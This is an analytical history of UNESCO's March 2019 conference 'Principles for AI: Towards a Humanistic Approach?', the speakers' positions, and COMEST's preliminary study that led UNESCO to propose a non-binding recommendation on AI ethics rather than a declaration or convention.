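# UNESCO's March 2019 conference "Principles for AI: Towards a Humanistic Approach?" and the decision to draft a global standard on AI ethics

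## How artificial intelligence reached UNESCO's agenda before March 2019

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, held a one-day conference on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), "Principles for AI: Towards a Humanistic Approach?", at its Paris headquarters on 4 March 2019. The government of Japan helped organise it, according to Digital Watch's *Principles for AI* (2019). UNESCO's *Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the aim as starting a dialogue on "human-centered" AI between governments, companies, engineers, academics, the media and civil society. The conference also opened Mobile Learning Week, the UN's main conference on new technologies in education.

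UNESCO had been holding meetings on AI since the spring of 2018, and its head commissioned a study of AI ethics that August, months before the March 2019 conference. In November 2019 UNESCO's member states gave its head a mandate to prepare an international instrument on the ethics of AI, the starting point of UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation on the ethics*, and in November 2021 they adopted the finished text. Because UNESCO's work on AI began before the conference, the mandate may not have been the conference's result.

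### How UNESCO works and what it can ask of states

UNESCO was founded in November 1945. The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) defines its purpose as serving peace and security by promoting collaboration among nations through education, science and culture. UNESCO is part of the UN system but has its own constitution, budget and membership, so a state can belong to one organisation and not the other.

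UNESCO's supreme body is the General Conference, where all member states meet every two years to set policy and the programme of work, with one vote each. The General Conference elects an Executive Board of 58 states, which oversees the programme between sessions and prepares the agenda for the next one. The staff, or Secretariat, work under a Director-General, whom the General Conference appoints every four years, according to IAMCR's *UNESCO key figures*. In 2019 the Director-General was Audrey Azoulay, a former French culture minister. The Director-General may put proposals to both bodies but has no vote in either. Azoulay could therefore commission a study or host a debate on AI, but the member states decided whether to write international norms.

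Such norms take three forms, which *From Policy to Praxis* (Walden, 2011) distinguishes by their force. A convention is a treaty that binds only the states that become parties to it. UNESCO's 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, for example, had 117 parties among the 193 member states when Walden wrote. Recommendations and declarations are not binding. A recommendation expresses an agreement to act in a particular direction, while a declaration rests on good faith and moral commitment.

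UNESCO recommendations and declarations are both non-binding, but a recommendation requires more of member states. According to the rules in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), in a recommendation the General Conference "formulates principles and norms for the international regulation of any particular question" and invites states to apply them through legislation or other steps. Adopting one takes a simple majority, while a convention needs two thirds. States do not have to follow a recommendation's content, but every member state, even one that voted against it, must submit the text to its competent national authorities within a year and report to UNESCO on what it has done. These rules cover only conventions and recommendations, so they impose neither duty when UNESCO adopts a declaration.

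Under the same rules, the General Conference may not take up a proposal for a convention or recommendation unless it comes with a preliminary study of the technical and legal aspects, which the Executive Board must have examined at least ninety days before the session. If the General Conference then agrees that an instrument is desirable, it cannot vote on the text until its next ordinary session. UNESCO therefore needed a study before it could begin, but the rules did not require a conference.

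It had been through similar exercises before. Donders and Tararas (2021), in *Mainstreaming Science and Human Rights in UNESCO*, describe a run of texts on the ethics of science that began in the 1990s:

- The Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights (1997) made consent the normal condition for research on a person's genome.
- The International Declaration on Human Genetic Data (2003) called for sharing the benefits of research with society as a whole, including new diagnostics and treatments.
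- The Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights (2005) extended the principle of shared benefits to any scientific research, with developing countries particularly in mind.
- The Declaration of Ethical Principles in relation to Climate Change (2017) added a precautionary rule, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

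A fifth text, the Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers (2017), replaced a 1974 text on the status of researchers. In a paper making the case for an AI instrument to the Executive Board in April 2019, UNESCO's Secretariat cited all five texts as evidence of the organisation's experience. The paper is annexed to UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo relativo a la ética* (2019), which went to the General Conference. Of the five texts, only the 2017 one was a recommendation. UNESCO's experts would propose a recommendation for AI too, a form that placed greater demands on states than most of UNESCO's earlier work on the ethics of science.

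Those experts came from COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology. UNESCO decided to establish it in 1997, with 18 appointed members from different professions and parts of the world and 10 more who held seats because of their posts in international scientific organisations (Sydnes 2021, *COMEST*). The members are independent and do not speak for governments. COMEST advises UNESCO and policymakers, and one of its tasks is to detect early signs of risk in new science and technology. It can propose norms but cannot adopt them. Before it turned to digital technology, it had reported on the precautionary principle, the teaching of ethics, nanotechnology, water and energy.

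### From robots to artificial intelligence

COMEST, an advisory body, came to AI through its work on robotics, which arose partly from concern about weapons. Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists that campaigns against weapons of mass destruction, has a seat on the commission through its president. According to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*, a Pugwash initiative prompted the commission to examine modern robotics. COMEST adopted the resulting report in September 2017. The report addressed armed drones and autonomous weapons, and recommended a complete ban on the development and use of autonomous weapons.

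The rest of the report dealt with civilian life. Robots had spread from factories to transport, health care, education, farming and the home, and COMEST wanted an ethical framework for them and a public debate. According to Gènéthique's *UNESCO's ethics commission publishes a report on robotics*, the commission thought that such machines unsettled ideas like responsibility and the ability to act, and noted that they relied more and more on AI. A study of AI was a natural next step. At the end of 2017, COMEST took up the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and network connections). That year, UNESCO's other expert committee on ethics, the International Bioethics Committee, adopted a report on big data and health.

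None of this yet amounted to a plan for an instrument, and neither did the 2018 meetings listed in the Secretariat's paper. The first was a forum in Buenos Aires in May on AI and the Internet of Things in sustainable cities. In June, the Brazilian and Turkish delegations to UNESCO held a seminar on AI in Paris. Two more Paris events followed in November: an open discussion at the Mozilla Foundation on AI, "knowledge societies" and good governance, and a session on AI, human rights and the UN's development goals at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy. The subjects and hosts varied, and the list looks more like several parts of UNESCO taking up the same topic separately than like one campaign, though the Secretariat later presented the events as a single course of reflection.

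UNESCO reports that in August 2018, between those meetings, Director-General Azoulay asked COMEST for a preliminary study on the ethics of AI. The request drew less public attention than the meetings but had the most direct bearing on the later decision. COMEST formed an extended working group for the study, with three outside experts. The stated reason was to inform UNESCO's own thinking, and nothing in the account shows that Azoulay had already settled on an international instrument. But UNESCO's rules required a preliminary study for any such instrument, and the Secretariat attached COMEST's text to its own paper in April 2019.

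On 12 and 13 December 2018 UNESCO and Mohammed VI Polytechnic University held a Forum on Artificial Intelligence in Africa at Benguérir, a town near Marrakech in Morocco. In its announcement, carried by IT Edge News, UNESCO cited AI already in use on the continent, in smartphone applications that help with schoolwork or monitor the breathing of newborns in maternity wards. BusinessDay quoted figures from the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, according to which Europe produced 28 per cent of AI papers in 2017, China 25 per cent and the United States 17 per cent. Africa did not appear in the survey. Experts at the forum attributed Africa's absence to private companies driving most of the work while governments showed little interest. The Cameroonian philosopher Ebenezer Njoh Mouelle told the audience that governments' failure to invest in academic research left the continent without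 a say in the technology's future.

The participants called for an AI strategy for Africa and for AI with a human dimension at its centre. Njoh Mouelle's complaint was about money and research capacity, which ethical principles do not supply, but it gave UNESCO a reason to want African governments to take part in writing any such principles.

In an article published in the United Nations magazine *UN Chronicle* on 21 December 2018, Azoulay described the Moroccan forum, which she placed in Marrakech, as the first in a series of regional debates (United Nations, 2018). She also announced a second international conference, to be held in Paris in the first half of 2019. She wrote that the dialogue "could eventually lead, with the agreement of Member States," to key ethical principles for AI, though that decision was not hers to make. She had therefore publicly presented the Paris conference as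 a stage on the way to possible principles more than two months before it met.

On 22 January 2019 the Secretariat briefed member states on what UNESCO planned to do about AI worldwide. Experts then held an international debate on whether the future of technology was cause for hope or fear. COMEST's working group dated its study 26 February, six days before the conference opened on 4 March, so the speakers could not have influenced it.

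### A crowded field

By then UNESCO was a latecomer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, had an expert group working on the principles it would adopt in May 2019. The European Commission had appointed a high-level expert group, which published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018. At the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states, a committee of experts was studying how automated data processing and AI affected human rights. Two other UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization, had a joint group on AI in health. There were also national reports, including the Villani report in France and a House of Lords report in Britain.

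Outside government, the IEEE, the world's largest association of engineers, ran a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, organised a meeting in California where researchers and entrepreneurs agreed the 23 Asilomar principles. In May 2018 the campaign groups Amnesty International and Access Now launched the Toronto Declaration, on equality and discrimination in machine learning. The Université de Montréal released the Montreal Declaration, the product of a long public consultation, that December.

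UNESCO had taken part in this work as a member of the OECD's expert group, an observer on the European Commission's, and a partner in the International Telecommunication Union's yearly AI summit. In her December article, Azoulay argued that the many initiatives lacked coordination, and that without a global discussion there would be a "pick-and-choose" approach to ethics. The Secretariat's paper likewise treated the growing number of regional and national statements in 2018 as a reason for a global text. But another set of principles would also give companies and governments one more to choose from, so this argument holds only if UNESCO's text could have a standing that the others lacked.

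UNESCO relied mostly on its membership for that standing. It had 193 member states in early 2019, against 36 in the OECD, and could include developing countries as equals in a debate that richer countries had so far held largely among themselves. Its second claim was its mandate in education, the sciences, culture and communication, all of which AI was likely to change. At a Council of Europe conference in Helsinki on 26 and 27 February 2019, its Assistant Director-General for communication and information, Moez Chakchouk, called the organisation "uniquely positioned" to host a worldwide dialogue on AI in these fields, as New City reported. He also offered an existing UNESCO framework, the principles of "Internet Universality", which its member states had endorsed in 2015. These principles call for an internet that is based on human rights, open, accessible to all and shaped by many kinds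 of participant.

Both claims were fair but incomplete. UNESCO's remit did not cover trade, product safety or defence, where much of the hard regulation of AI would have to happen, and COMEST's call for a ban on autonomous weapons had already gone beyond that remit. The gap in UNESCO's membership was more awkward. The United States, home to most of the largest AI companies, had left on 31 December 2018, nine weeks before the conference, but still had a seat at the OECD.

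## Who spoke on 4 March 2019 and what they argued

The conference took up the first day of Mobile Learning Week, which ran from 4 to 8 March. It was free and open to anyone who registered, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO Conference* (2019). That listing dates the conference 4-5 March, while UNESCO's own documents give only 4 March. The discrepancy probably comes from the policy forum on AI in education held on 5 March, which ITU's *Mobile Learning Week 2019* (2019) lists as a separate part of the programme.

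More than 1,500 people from about 140 countries attended the week's events, and 37 panellists took part in the conference, according to UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development* (2019), the official report on the week. Four plenary sessions followed the opening speeches and keynotes. The first covered the opportunities and challenges of AI. The second, on its "universality", had two halves, one about including every region of the world and the other about including companies, citizens and experts as well as governments. The third was about what a human-centred ethics of AI would be, and the last covered "new architectures" for international cooperation.

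The speakers included ministers from the United Arab Emirates and Slovenia, executives from IBM, the Chinese internet company Tencent and the Japanese electronics company NEC, academics from five continents, and senior officials of the UN, the European Commission and the World Bank. UNESCO's list of speakers includes no US government officials and nobody from Google, Amazon, Facebook or Microsoft.

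### The opening speeches and keynotes

Azoulay compared AI with the advances of the Neolithic age and the invention of printing. She said it might be too early to regulate AI, but the world soon had to define ethical principles and set up a multilateral framework on matters such as transparency, bias and inclusion. She wanted that debate to happen before the technologies had developed too far. Digital Watch reported her argument that the data people supply define an AI system and represent choices, so people around the world, not only technical scientists, needed to discuss those choices.

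In December Azoulay had presented such principles only as a possibility. In March, before any panellist spoke, she said "the time is more than ripe" to define them. She also announced that COMEST had produced a first report on AI for member states to work from.

Angel Gurría, Secretary-General of the OECD, followed her. He worried that AI would build human prejudices into automated decisions, as it already had in hiring and criminal justice. The principles the OECD's expert group was drafting covered human-centred values, fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability. The OECD also planned an observatory of AI policy, to keep its work consistent with that of UNESCO, the European Union, the G7, the G20 and the IEEE.

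Gurría was there to present a set of principles, but he also complained that several already existed and that this confused everyone. He proposed that each organisation work in its own field until it was time to consolidate the results into common principles, norms and rules. According to Gènéthique's *UNESCO promotes reflection on a “humanistic approach” to artificial intelligence* (2019), he stressed UNESCO's essential role in coordinating the discussions. But coordinating discussions is a smaller task than writing a global standard, and Gurría's timetable was slower than Azoulay's.

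Tapiwa Chiwewe, a research manager at IBM Research Africa, gave the technical introduction. He explained that the main methods behind recent progress, such as neural networks, were decades old and had suddenly succeeded because of the growth of data and computing power. He said that people were good at common sense and value judgements, and machines at large-scale mathematics and finding patterns, so AI should augment human intelligence rather than replace it. That required trust, he argued. Before UNESCO began its own list, IBM had drawn up five areas of ethical focus to build that trust: accountability, value alignment, explainability, fairness and users' rights over their data.

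The main keynote came from Cédric Villani, a member of the French parliament and winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He had written the 2018 report on French and European AI strategy. When he was a student, he recalled, people had advised him against AI because it had no future. He built his speech on three words:

- "Experimentation", because nobody could know in advance which approaches would work, so governments had to fund research.
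- "Sharing", which called for legal frameworks and international projects that helped people to exchange ideas and trust one another.
- "Sovereignty", which meant both human control over algorithms and the independence of states in the race to develop AI. Villani wanted to avoid a new cold war over AI and robots, and feared that two powerful players, presumably the United States and China, would squeeze the European Union between them.

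The second and third of these are in tension, because a government that wants to protect its independence in AI has a reason to keep its data and research to itself. In the published accounts, Villani did not resolve this.

In his closing warning, Villani worried about excessive caution as well as misuse. UNESCO's press release of 6 March, which survives in Electronic Design's *Participants at Global UNESCO Conference on artificial intelligence urge rights-based governance* (2019), quotes him as saying, "The danger is ourselves, if we fail to rise to the challenge." On its own, this sounds like a call for firmer governance, but UNESCO's longer report continues the quotation: "If we are too cautious, we will be delaying the benefits." Similarly, Gènéthique quotes him as saying that "the goal should not be to hastily establish standards" but to open a debate and find a basis for common values.

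The other keynotes focused less on principles. Nanjira Sambuli of the World Wide Web Foundation and Philip Dawson of the company Element AI pointed out that about half of the world's people still had no internet access, and asked whether the goal should be inclusive AI or an inclusive society. They suggested boards of data trustees to develop and apply ethical, consent-based practices for using data. This was one of the day's few proposals for a specific institution. Marcus Goddard of Netexplo, a network that tracks digital innovations, described systems that already made decisions on their own, such as a prosthetic hand that uses a camera and AI to adjust its actions.

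### New principles or existing law

The panellists mostly made separate statements rather than answering one another directly, so their disagreements appear only when comparing their positions. Digital Watch recorded who said what in the first two plenaries, while UNESCO's report summarises each discussion without attributing views to individuals.

Nicolas Economou, head of the legal technology company H5, came closest to questioning the conference's premise. He argued that the law already had a set of agreed and shared principles, and that the task was to translate them to AI. He thought it extremely hard to discuss AI governance in the abstract, and wanted people to think about it through institutions. He added that AI could serve the values behind the law in some areas of law. Others in the session were more worried about its use in courts. UNESCO's session summary mentions places where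 AI helped decide how long people spent in prison or when to take children from their families, and warns that such use without proper human oversight undermines the function of the law.

Raja Chatila, a professor of AI, robotics and ethics at Sorbonne University, described a third approach, the IEEE's initiative to turn ethical principles into technical standards so that engineers would build ethics into a product from the start. During the same week, Guy Berger, UNESCO's director for freedom of expression and media development, argued that AI should follow the organisation's existing Internet Universality principles of 2015, Digital Watch reported.

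UNESCO's report does not settle the matter. Its summary of the second plenary advises drawing on existing standards and regulations because people understand them well, while its summary of the last plenary warns that existing laws are fast becoming unfit for purpose. Both can be true. For example, the principle that an accused person may challenge the evidence is old and widely accepted, but a court may have no procedure for challenging a software-generated risk score. If that is the problem, UNESCO would still have work to do under Economou's argument, but it would be applying agreed principles to new cases. Azoulay had spoken instead of defining principles as a foundation.

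### Acting now or understanding first

Bunmi Banjo, managing director of Kuvora, said that governments were not making policy as fast as the technology was changing. She also warned against an "efficiency trap", in which people adopt whatever works fastest without asking whether it is just, even though the decisions would affect humanity for decades. Other speakers argued that international norms had historically followed new technology, but that for AI they needed to anticipate it.

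Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, agreed that principles should shape the technology, but said that discussing its ethics required a better understanding of how people used it. Jernej Pikalo, Slovenia's minister of education, science and sport, said that governments could regulate AI only once they understood all the issues that its applications raised. Slovenia was setting up an AI centre to develop that understanding, as part of a wider network of laboratories.

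Their argument has some force, since a rule for a use that nobody has studied may well fail to address the real harm. But wanting to understand AI before regulating it did not mean delaying its use. Al Olama's government was already introducing AI in health care, tourism, safety and security, and planned to export AI expertise. A state that learns about a technology by using it on its population runs the risks that the rules are meant to prevent, and acquires an interest in the systems it has bought. Azoulay took a position between the two sides, favoring ethical principles soon and regulation later. This would satisfy the ministers only if the principles were general enough not to depend on the details they still wanted to learn.

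### Whether technology is neutral

Katsumi Emura, NEC's chief technology officer, argued that technology, including AI, is neutral and that the ethical questions lie in its design. Marija Manojlovic of the Global Partnership to End Violence Against Children argued that violence and discrimination in the data carried over into applications, including the algorithms that increasingly informed important court decisions. Hawa Ba, head of the Senegal office of the foundation OSIWA, blamed biases in AI practices for inequalities in the world. AI can make those inequalities worse, but most of them are much older than AI, so her argument is hard to accept as a general claim.

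An example from the first session shows how bias can arise unintentionally. Image-recognition software recognized weddings in photographs only if they were Western ones with a white dress.

UNESCO's report tells this story and adds that AI itself is neutral, because the outcome depends on how people choose the data, design the algorithms and use the technology. The press release instead stressed that "data is not neutral". Emura and Manojlovic disagreed less than the word "neutral" suggests, since both traced the problem to human choices. But calling a finished system neutral places responsibility on the people who use it, while Manojlovic's argument also holds responsible those who collected the data and built the system. UNESCO's Executive Board later took the view that AI is not neutral.

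Manojlovic was not hostile to the technology either. Her organisation had developed an AI tool that helped police identify children suffering violence more quickly, and police in thirty countries had used it.

### Universal rules and local context

The second plenary was about how AI could be universal, a word the speakers understood differently. Abdoulaye Baniré Diallo, a professor at the Université du Québec à Montréal, took it to mean equal access, wherever people came from. He wanted support for education in developing countries, where the gap with richer countries was still wide. Miguel Luengo-Oroz, chief data scientist at the UN's Global Pulse initiative, took it to mean long-term planning guided by solidarity, with experts from many fields and countries working alongside AI specialists. A global text could include both aims, but a commitment to equal access would not pay for the schools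 and networks Diallo had in mind.

In the first session, Davor Orlic, chief operating officer of the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, said the first step towards closing the divide between AI and governance was to understand the context and place the challenges and opportunities within it. (Digital Watch names him as a panellist, but UNESCO's published list omits him and includes the Mexican researcher Luis Enrique Sucar.) Ba wanted both local and global answers. Nicolas Miailhe, president of the think tank The Future Society, offered "pluralism" and "social contract" as the key words, which suggests a common agreement that leaves room for different values. In the published account, he did not specify who would settle a conflict between those values.

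Speakers also differed over who should take part. Anriette Esterhuysen of the Association for Progressive Communications, which works on internet access and rights, wanted human rights in the discussion and better education about governance. Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, the OECD's Deputy Secretary-General, wanted philosophers and psychologists involved alongside engineers. François Taddei, director of a French interdisciplinary research centre, called for new ways of involving people and for experiments in collective intelligence. None of them objected to a global discussion, but a text that experts wrote and governments negotiated would not provide the kind of participation Taddei wanted.

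The third plenary dealt most directly with ethics. Sang Wook Yi, a South Korean philosopher and member of COMEST, moderated it. The organisers asked the panel whether the meaning of human-centred AI varied by region. The panel included scholars from Brazil, China, South Africa and Britain, as well as Osamu Sudo, who chaired Japan's council on social principles for human-centric AI. They agreed that UNESCO could bring an ethical voice to the subject. UNESCO's summary records no answer to the regional question, but it lists matters for further work, including the many people in developing countries whom AI projects might disregard.

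### Whether voluntary rules are enough

In the last plenary, Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond, the UN's Assistant Secretary-General for Strategic Coordination, described the growing preference for non-binding agreements as part of a shift among states from cooperation to competition. "But we cannot rely on everyone to be good," he said, according to the text published by Electronic Design. He warned that if AI were left to the market, it would produce useful applications, but privacy would suffer and inequality would grow, which would help to polarise societies.

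Most private organisations preferred non-binding rules or "soft governance", according to UNESCO's summary of the session. In the first plenary, Tencent's Seng Yee Lau had spoken of companies sharing responsibility with policymakers and complementing their work. The case for voluntary rules is that they are quicker to agree and easier to revise, which matters for a technology that changes fast. The panel also wanted regulation that could keep pace. Hochschild objected that the actors most likely to do harm are the least likely to follow voluntary rules.

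Gabriella Battaini-Dragoni, Deputy Secretary General of the Council of Europe, argued from rights that states had already accepted. "Living in the digital age does not make human rights obsolete," she told the panel, according to the Council of Europe's *The Deputy Secretary General at the UNESCO High Level Conference* (2019). The Council's main treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, is binding, and a court applies it. On this view, governments that use AI already have obligations, even before new principles are agreed. However, the convention covers only the Council's members and binds states rather than companies.

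Hochschild's warning was awkward for UNESCO because a recommendation or declaration would be another non-binding text. Only a convention would have begun to address his objection, and no one proposes one in the published accounts of the session.

### The claim of consensus and the question of an outcome text

UNESCO announced in its press release that there was a "clear consensus" on the need for human-centred governance of AI. This is fair, since nobody on record argued that AI should serve something other than people or that it needed no governance. But the position was general enough for the head of an AI ministry, a Tencent executive and a human rights official to accept, and it committed none of them to much. The speakers differed on whether the principles already existed, how soon to write them and whether they should be binding, and UNESCO had to settle these questions before it could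 draft an instrument.

The release also states that all speakers highlighted the need to develop principles. Economou's contribution does not fit this well, because he argued that the law already had them. Nobody held a vote on the question. The only recorded measure of opinion came in the last session, when the organisers asked the audience how optimistic they were that UNESCO and other international organisations could coordinate developments in AI. More than 200 people answered through the conference app, and on average they were "relatively optimistic". The poll measured confidence in the organisations, not agreement on the need for principles, and the respondents had chosen to attend a UNESCO conference.

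The conference almost certainly adopted no declaration, set of principles or other outcome text. UNESCO had not promised one; in its advance announcement, it wrote of encouraging dialogue. Its report on the week describes the speeches and sessions at length but mentions no such text, although it does cite the Beijing Consensus, a document on AI and education from a separate UNESCO conference in China that May. On 10 April, in the description of a UNESCO session in ITU's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), UNESCO still maintained that no global ethical framework or principles for AI existed. It had used almost the same words for the third plenary in March, so it may have copied the sentence, but keeping it would have been odd if the conference had just agreed on principles.

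In a lecture in Paris on 7 May, *(Re)Construire la confiance dans les technologies*, Azoulay (2019) said that the March conference had deepened the reflection UNESCO had begun in 2018. She mentioned no text from the conference, and she traced the proposal for a recommendation to COMEST's report.

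## Why UNESCO's experts proposed a recommendation

The report that Azoulay credited in May was COMEST's "Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", dated 26 February. Two COMEST philosophers, Peter-Paul Verbeek of the Netherlands and Marie-Hélène Parizeau of Canada, coordinated the extended working group that wrote it. UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019) includes a Spanish version, with a disclaimer that the study is not exhaustive and does not necessarily represent the views of member states.

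Some of the group had links to the conference speakers. One member, John Shawe-Taylor, was head of computer science at University College London. In an interview, AI4D's *John Shawe-Taylor, University College London on the importance of a Network* (2019), he said that he also held a UNESCO chair in AI and was a director of the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, a British charity that works on AI for education and sustainable development. The foundation's chief operating officer was Davor Orlic, whom Digital Watch named as a panellist on 4 March. Another member of the group belonged to the IEEE's ethics initiative, which Raja Chatila described at the conference. Because of these links, agreement between the study and the speakers is weak evidence that two separate groups reached the same view. The links are not improper, since UNESCO would naturally turn to specialists it knew.

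### What makes AI hard to govern

The working group described AI as a cognitive technology. It performs tasks that once required a human mind, so it directly affects UNESCO's fields of education, science, culture and communication. This was the group's main reason for thinking UNESCO should be involved.

The group also explained why AI is difficult for governments to control. Private multinational companies do much of the development, using almost unlimited computing power and data from billions of people. The technology has no fixed location, so a state cannot inspect it as it would a factory. The training data contain biases. Even the developers cannot fully predict or explain a system's decisions, which makes it hard to establish who is at fault when one causes harm.

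The Secretariat overstated the case for global action when it concluded in its April paper that, because the technology is transnational, lasting solutions were possible only at the global level. A large market can regulate multinationals on its own. The European Union's data protection law, for example, had applied since May 2018 and already covered many foreign companies that handled the data of people in the EU. The argument for a common standard is stronger for small or poor countries, which have much less leverage.

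Much of the study goes through UNESCO's fields one by one. In science, the group thought AI challenged existing ideas of understanding and explanation. For example, a system might correctly predict which molecule will make a good drug without researchers being able to understand why. In culture, the group was concerned about artists' rights and pay once AI was used in creative work.

### The twelve principles

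The study ends with suggestions for an instrument, including twelve "generic principles":

- Human rights: AI should comply with international human rights standards.
- Inclusiveness: it should avoid bias, allow for diversity and not create a new digital divide.
- Flourishing: it should improve people's quality of life.
- Autonomy: humans should keep control at all times.
- Explainability: a system should be able to give some insight into how it works.
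- Transparency: the data used to train a system should be open to scrutiny.
- Awareness and literacy: citizens need a basic understanding of algorithms and AI.
- Responsibility: developers and companies should consider ethics when they design autonomous systems.
- Accountability: there should be a way to determine who answers for a system's decisions and behaviour.
- Democracy: governments and companies should develop and use AI in line with democratic principles.
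- Good governance: governments should report regularly on their use of AI in policing, intelligence and security.
- Sustainability: the benefits of AI have to be weighed against the environmental impact of producing it, including the hardware.

Explainability is about how a system reaches a result, and transparency is about what it learned from. Verbeek later illustrated the need for transparency with an Amazon recruitment algorithm that had learned from the profiles of people who had succeeded at the company. They were a narrow group, and the algorithm favoured similar candidates. Responsibility applies to developers while they are designing a system, and accountability applies once it is in use and someone has to answer for what it did.

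Autonomy is the most demanding principle as written. It requires human control "at all times", which is hard to reconcile with systems that act without waiting for a person, such as the prosthetic hand Marcus Goddard described at the conference. In April, Verbeek explained the principle less strictly, saying that people should be able to recognise how AI affects their choices and take a critical attitude to it, but need not be entirely free of its influence. A law based on his version would allow many things that one based on the written principle would forbid.

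Most of the principles state aims without specifying who must do what, but good governance calls for a specific action by governments, in areas where they tend to be secretive.

### A recommendation instead of a declaration

The working group compared two forms for the instrument, a declaration and a recommendation. Many declarations on AI ethics already existed, and the group thought that another risked being one more list of abstract principles and might not become a text that others cite and build on. This was a frank admission for a UNESCO body, since UNESCO's main texts on bioethics were themselves declarations.

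The group accepted that a recommendation would take longer. If states requested one in November 2019, they could not adopt it before 2021. But a recommendation would let UNESCO add specific proposals to the principles, and member states would have to report on what they had done. The group also expected a recommendation to complement the OECD's work, which they saw as focused on the economy.

A recommendation is no more binding than a declaration, so its advantage depends on the policy detail and the reporting. Only the reporting comes automatically with a recommendation. The rules allow detailed proposals in a declaration and don't require them in a recommendation, so the level of detail depends on what governments will accept. Karine Perset, an economist at the OECD, said in April 2019 that the OECD's text had to be as short as possible because governments needed to agree on it, and that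 the detail was in a companion document, according to captions published by ITU. UNESCO would be seeking agreement on a more detailed text among more than five times as many member states.

It seems to have kept this aim throughout the drafting. Feinholz (2021) gave the presentation *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* as UNESCO's head of bioethics and ethics of science, two months before the adoption. She listed an "emphasis on how", through policy areas, among the features that made the draft unique.

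Reporting is a modest obligation, because each government describes its own record and UNESCO cannot punish a bad one. It can still be useful, because a ministry has to find out what its government is doing before it can report, and critics then have an official account to challenge. But UNESCO did not always rely on this argument. When journalists raised the non-binding form in 2021, officials appealed to goodwill, which they could have done equally well with a declaration. They answered that member states realised the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021).

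UNESCO's work would also overlap with the OECD's more than the working group suggested. Of the five principles that Perset listed, only inclusive growth and well-being had much to do with economics. Gurría had outlined the others at the conference, and several of them are also among COMEST's twelve. Perset's list did not include democracy, AI's environmental impact or public understanding of AI, so UNESCO had something to add. However, the OECD's text was also a recommendation, so UNESCO's would need different content to stand out.

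### The case for a binding convention

A convention, like a recommendation, could have contained detailed policies and required states to report, but it would also have bound the states that joined. The working group did not discuss a convention in its comparison, "Declaration vs. Recommendation", where it argued against a declaration. The Secretariat made the case for a non-binding text, writing that a recommendation would be more flexible and better suited to the complexity of the ethical questions. Since a declaration is just as flexible, this argument only rules out a convention.

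The Secretariat also claimed that the reports cited in COMEST's study all found that a global, non-binding recommendation was urgently needed. That seems very unlikely, since they include national reports on AI from France, Britain and the United States, and the American one dates from 2016, well before UNESCO began to consider an instrument.

Still, there were good reasons to avoid a treaty in 2019. The working group noted that there was no universally agreed definition of AI, and a treaty has to define what it covers. A treaty would also have needed a two-thirds majority, and states could then have declined to join. The countries with the largest AI industries might well have declined, and the United States was no longer a member of UNESCO. A recommendation would at least place a small obligation on every member state.

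The strongest argument for a convention instead starts from the group's own account of why AI is hard to govern. If multinational companies build systems whose decisions nobody can fully explain, people whom those systems treat unfairly need rights that courts will enforce. A convention can oblige governments to create such rights, while a recommendation can only ask them to. A convention would also partly answer Hochschild's objection that voluntary rules do not restrain the worst actors, although only in the states that joined.

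On 11 September 2019, two months before UNESCO's member states made their decision, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers set up a committee to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The Council of Europe linked this work to states' existing duties under the European Convention on Human Rights and to the need to protect individuals' rights effectively as technology develops. The treaty that followed opened for signature in September 2024, almost three years after UNESCO adopted its recommendation.

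The non-binding route was faster, and UNESCO could have planned to follow it with a binding convention on AI. It had adopted a declaration on cultural diversity in 2001 and a binding convention on the diversity of cultural expressions in 2005. The Secretariat's paper does not discuss taking a similar approach to AI.

### Verbeek's presentation at the WSIS Forum

Verbeek presented the study in Geneva on 10 April 2019 at the WSIS Forum, a yearly UN meeting that follows up on the World Summit on the Information Society. He was one of ten panellists in the session, and each had about two minutes for opening remarks. The moderator, Sasha Rubel of UNESCO, said the organisation's Executive Board was discussing the study in Paris at that moment.

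ITU's live captions are not a verbatim record, but they give a clear idea of Verbeek's argument. He called AI a technology of the mind and compared it to writing and the printing press, which had changed how people remember and how science works. The study had mentioned Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Verbeek said that AI was not going to take over the world, and that framing the discussion around a takeover kept people from asking how to deal with AI well.

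He thought the study's main contribution was to extend the discussion from individuals to communities. Individual autonomy and accountability mattered, but so did cultural diversity, gender diversity and democracy that involved more than voting. He thought ethical discussions often missed these values. He also disliked the habit of presenting AI ethics as a struggle between a West where companies own people's data and an East where the state does. He wanted a global framework that included everyone.

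Verbeek said that many organisations were drawing up lists of principles and that "they all look the same." The working group had rejected another declaration for a similar reason, but Verbeek did not make the connection. Although Rubel asked him for the study's main conclusions, the captions do not show him mentioning the proposal for a recommendation. He had only a few minutes, and the choice was already before the Board.

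Another panellist, Amandeep Singh Gill, who ran the secretariat of a UN panel on digital cooperation, said there were more than 100 initiatives on AI principles and that he worried about their proliferation. He thought it more important to put principles into practice, partly because their order of priority changes from one use of AI to another. His view supports the working group's preference for specific proposals, but it also raises the question of whether the world needed another set of principles from UNESCO.

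Salma Abbasi, who headed the eWorldwide Group, said there had been enough deliberation and that governments needed to hold companies to minimum standards. Konstantinos Karachalios, a managing director at the IEEE, also wanted regulation. He said engineers' best efforts would not be enough unless politicians stopped letting the "data barons" intimidate them. His view that voluntary standards needed legislation alongside them carries some weight, since the IEEE's own contribution consisted largely of such standards.

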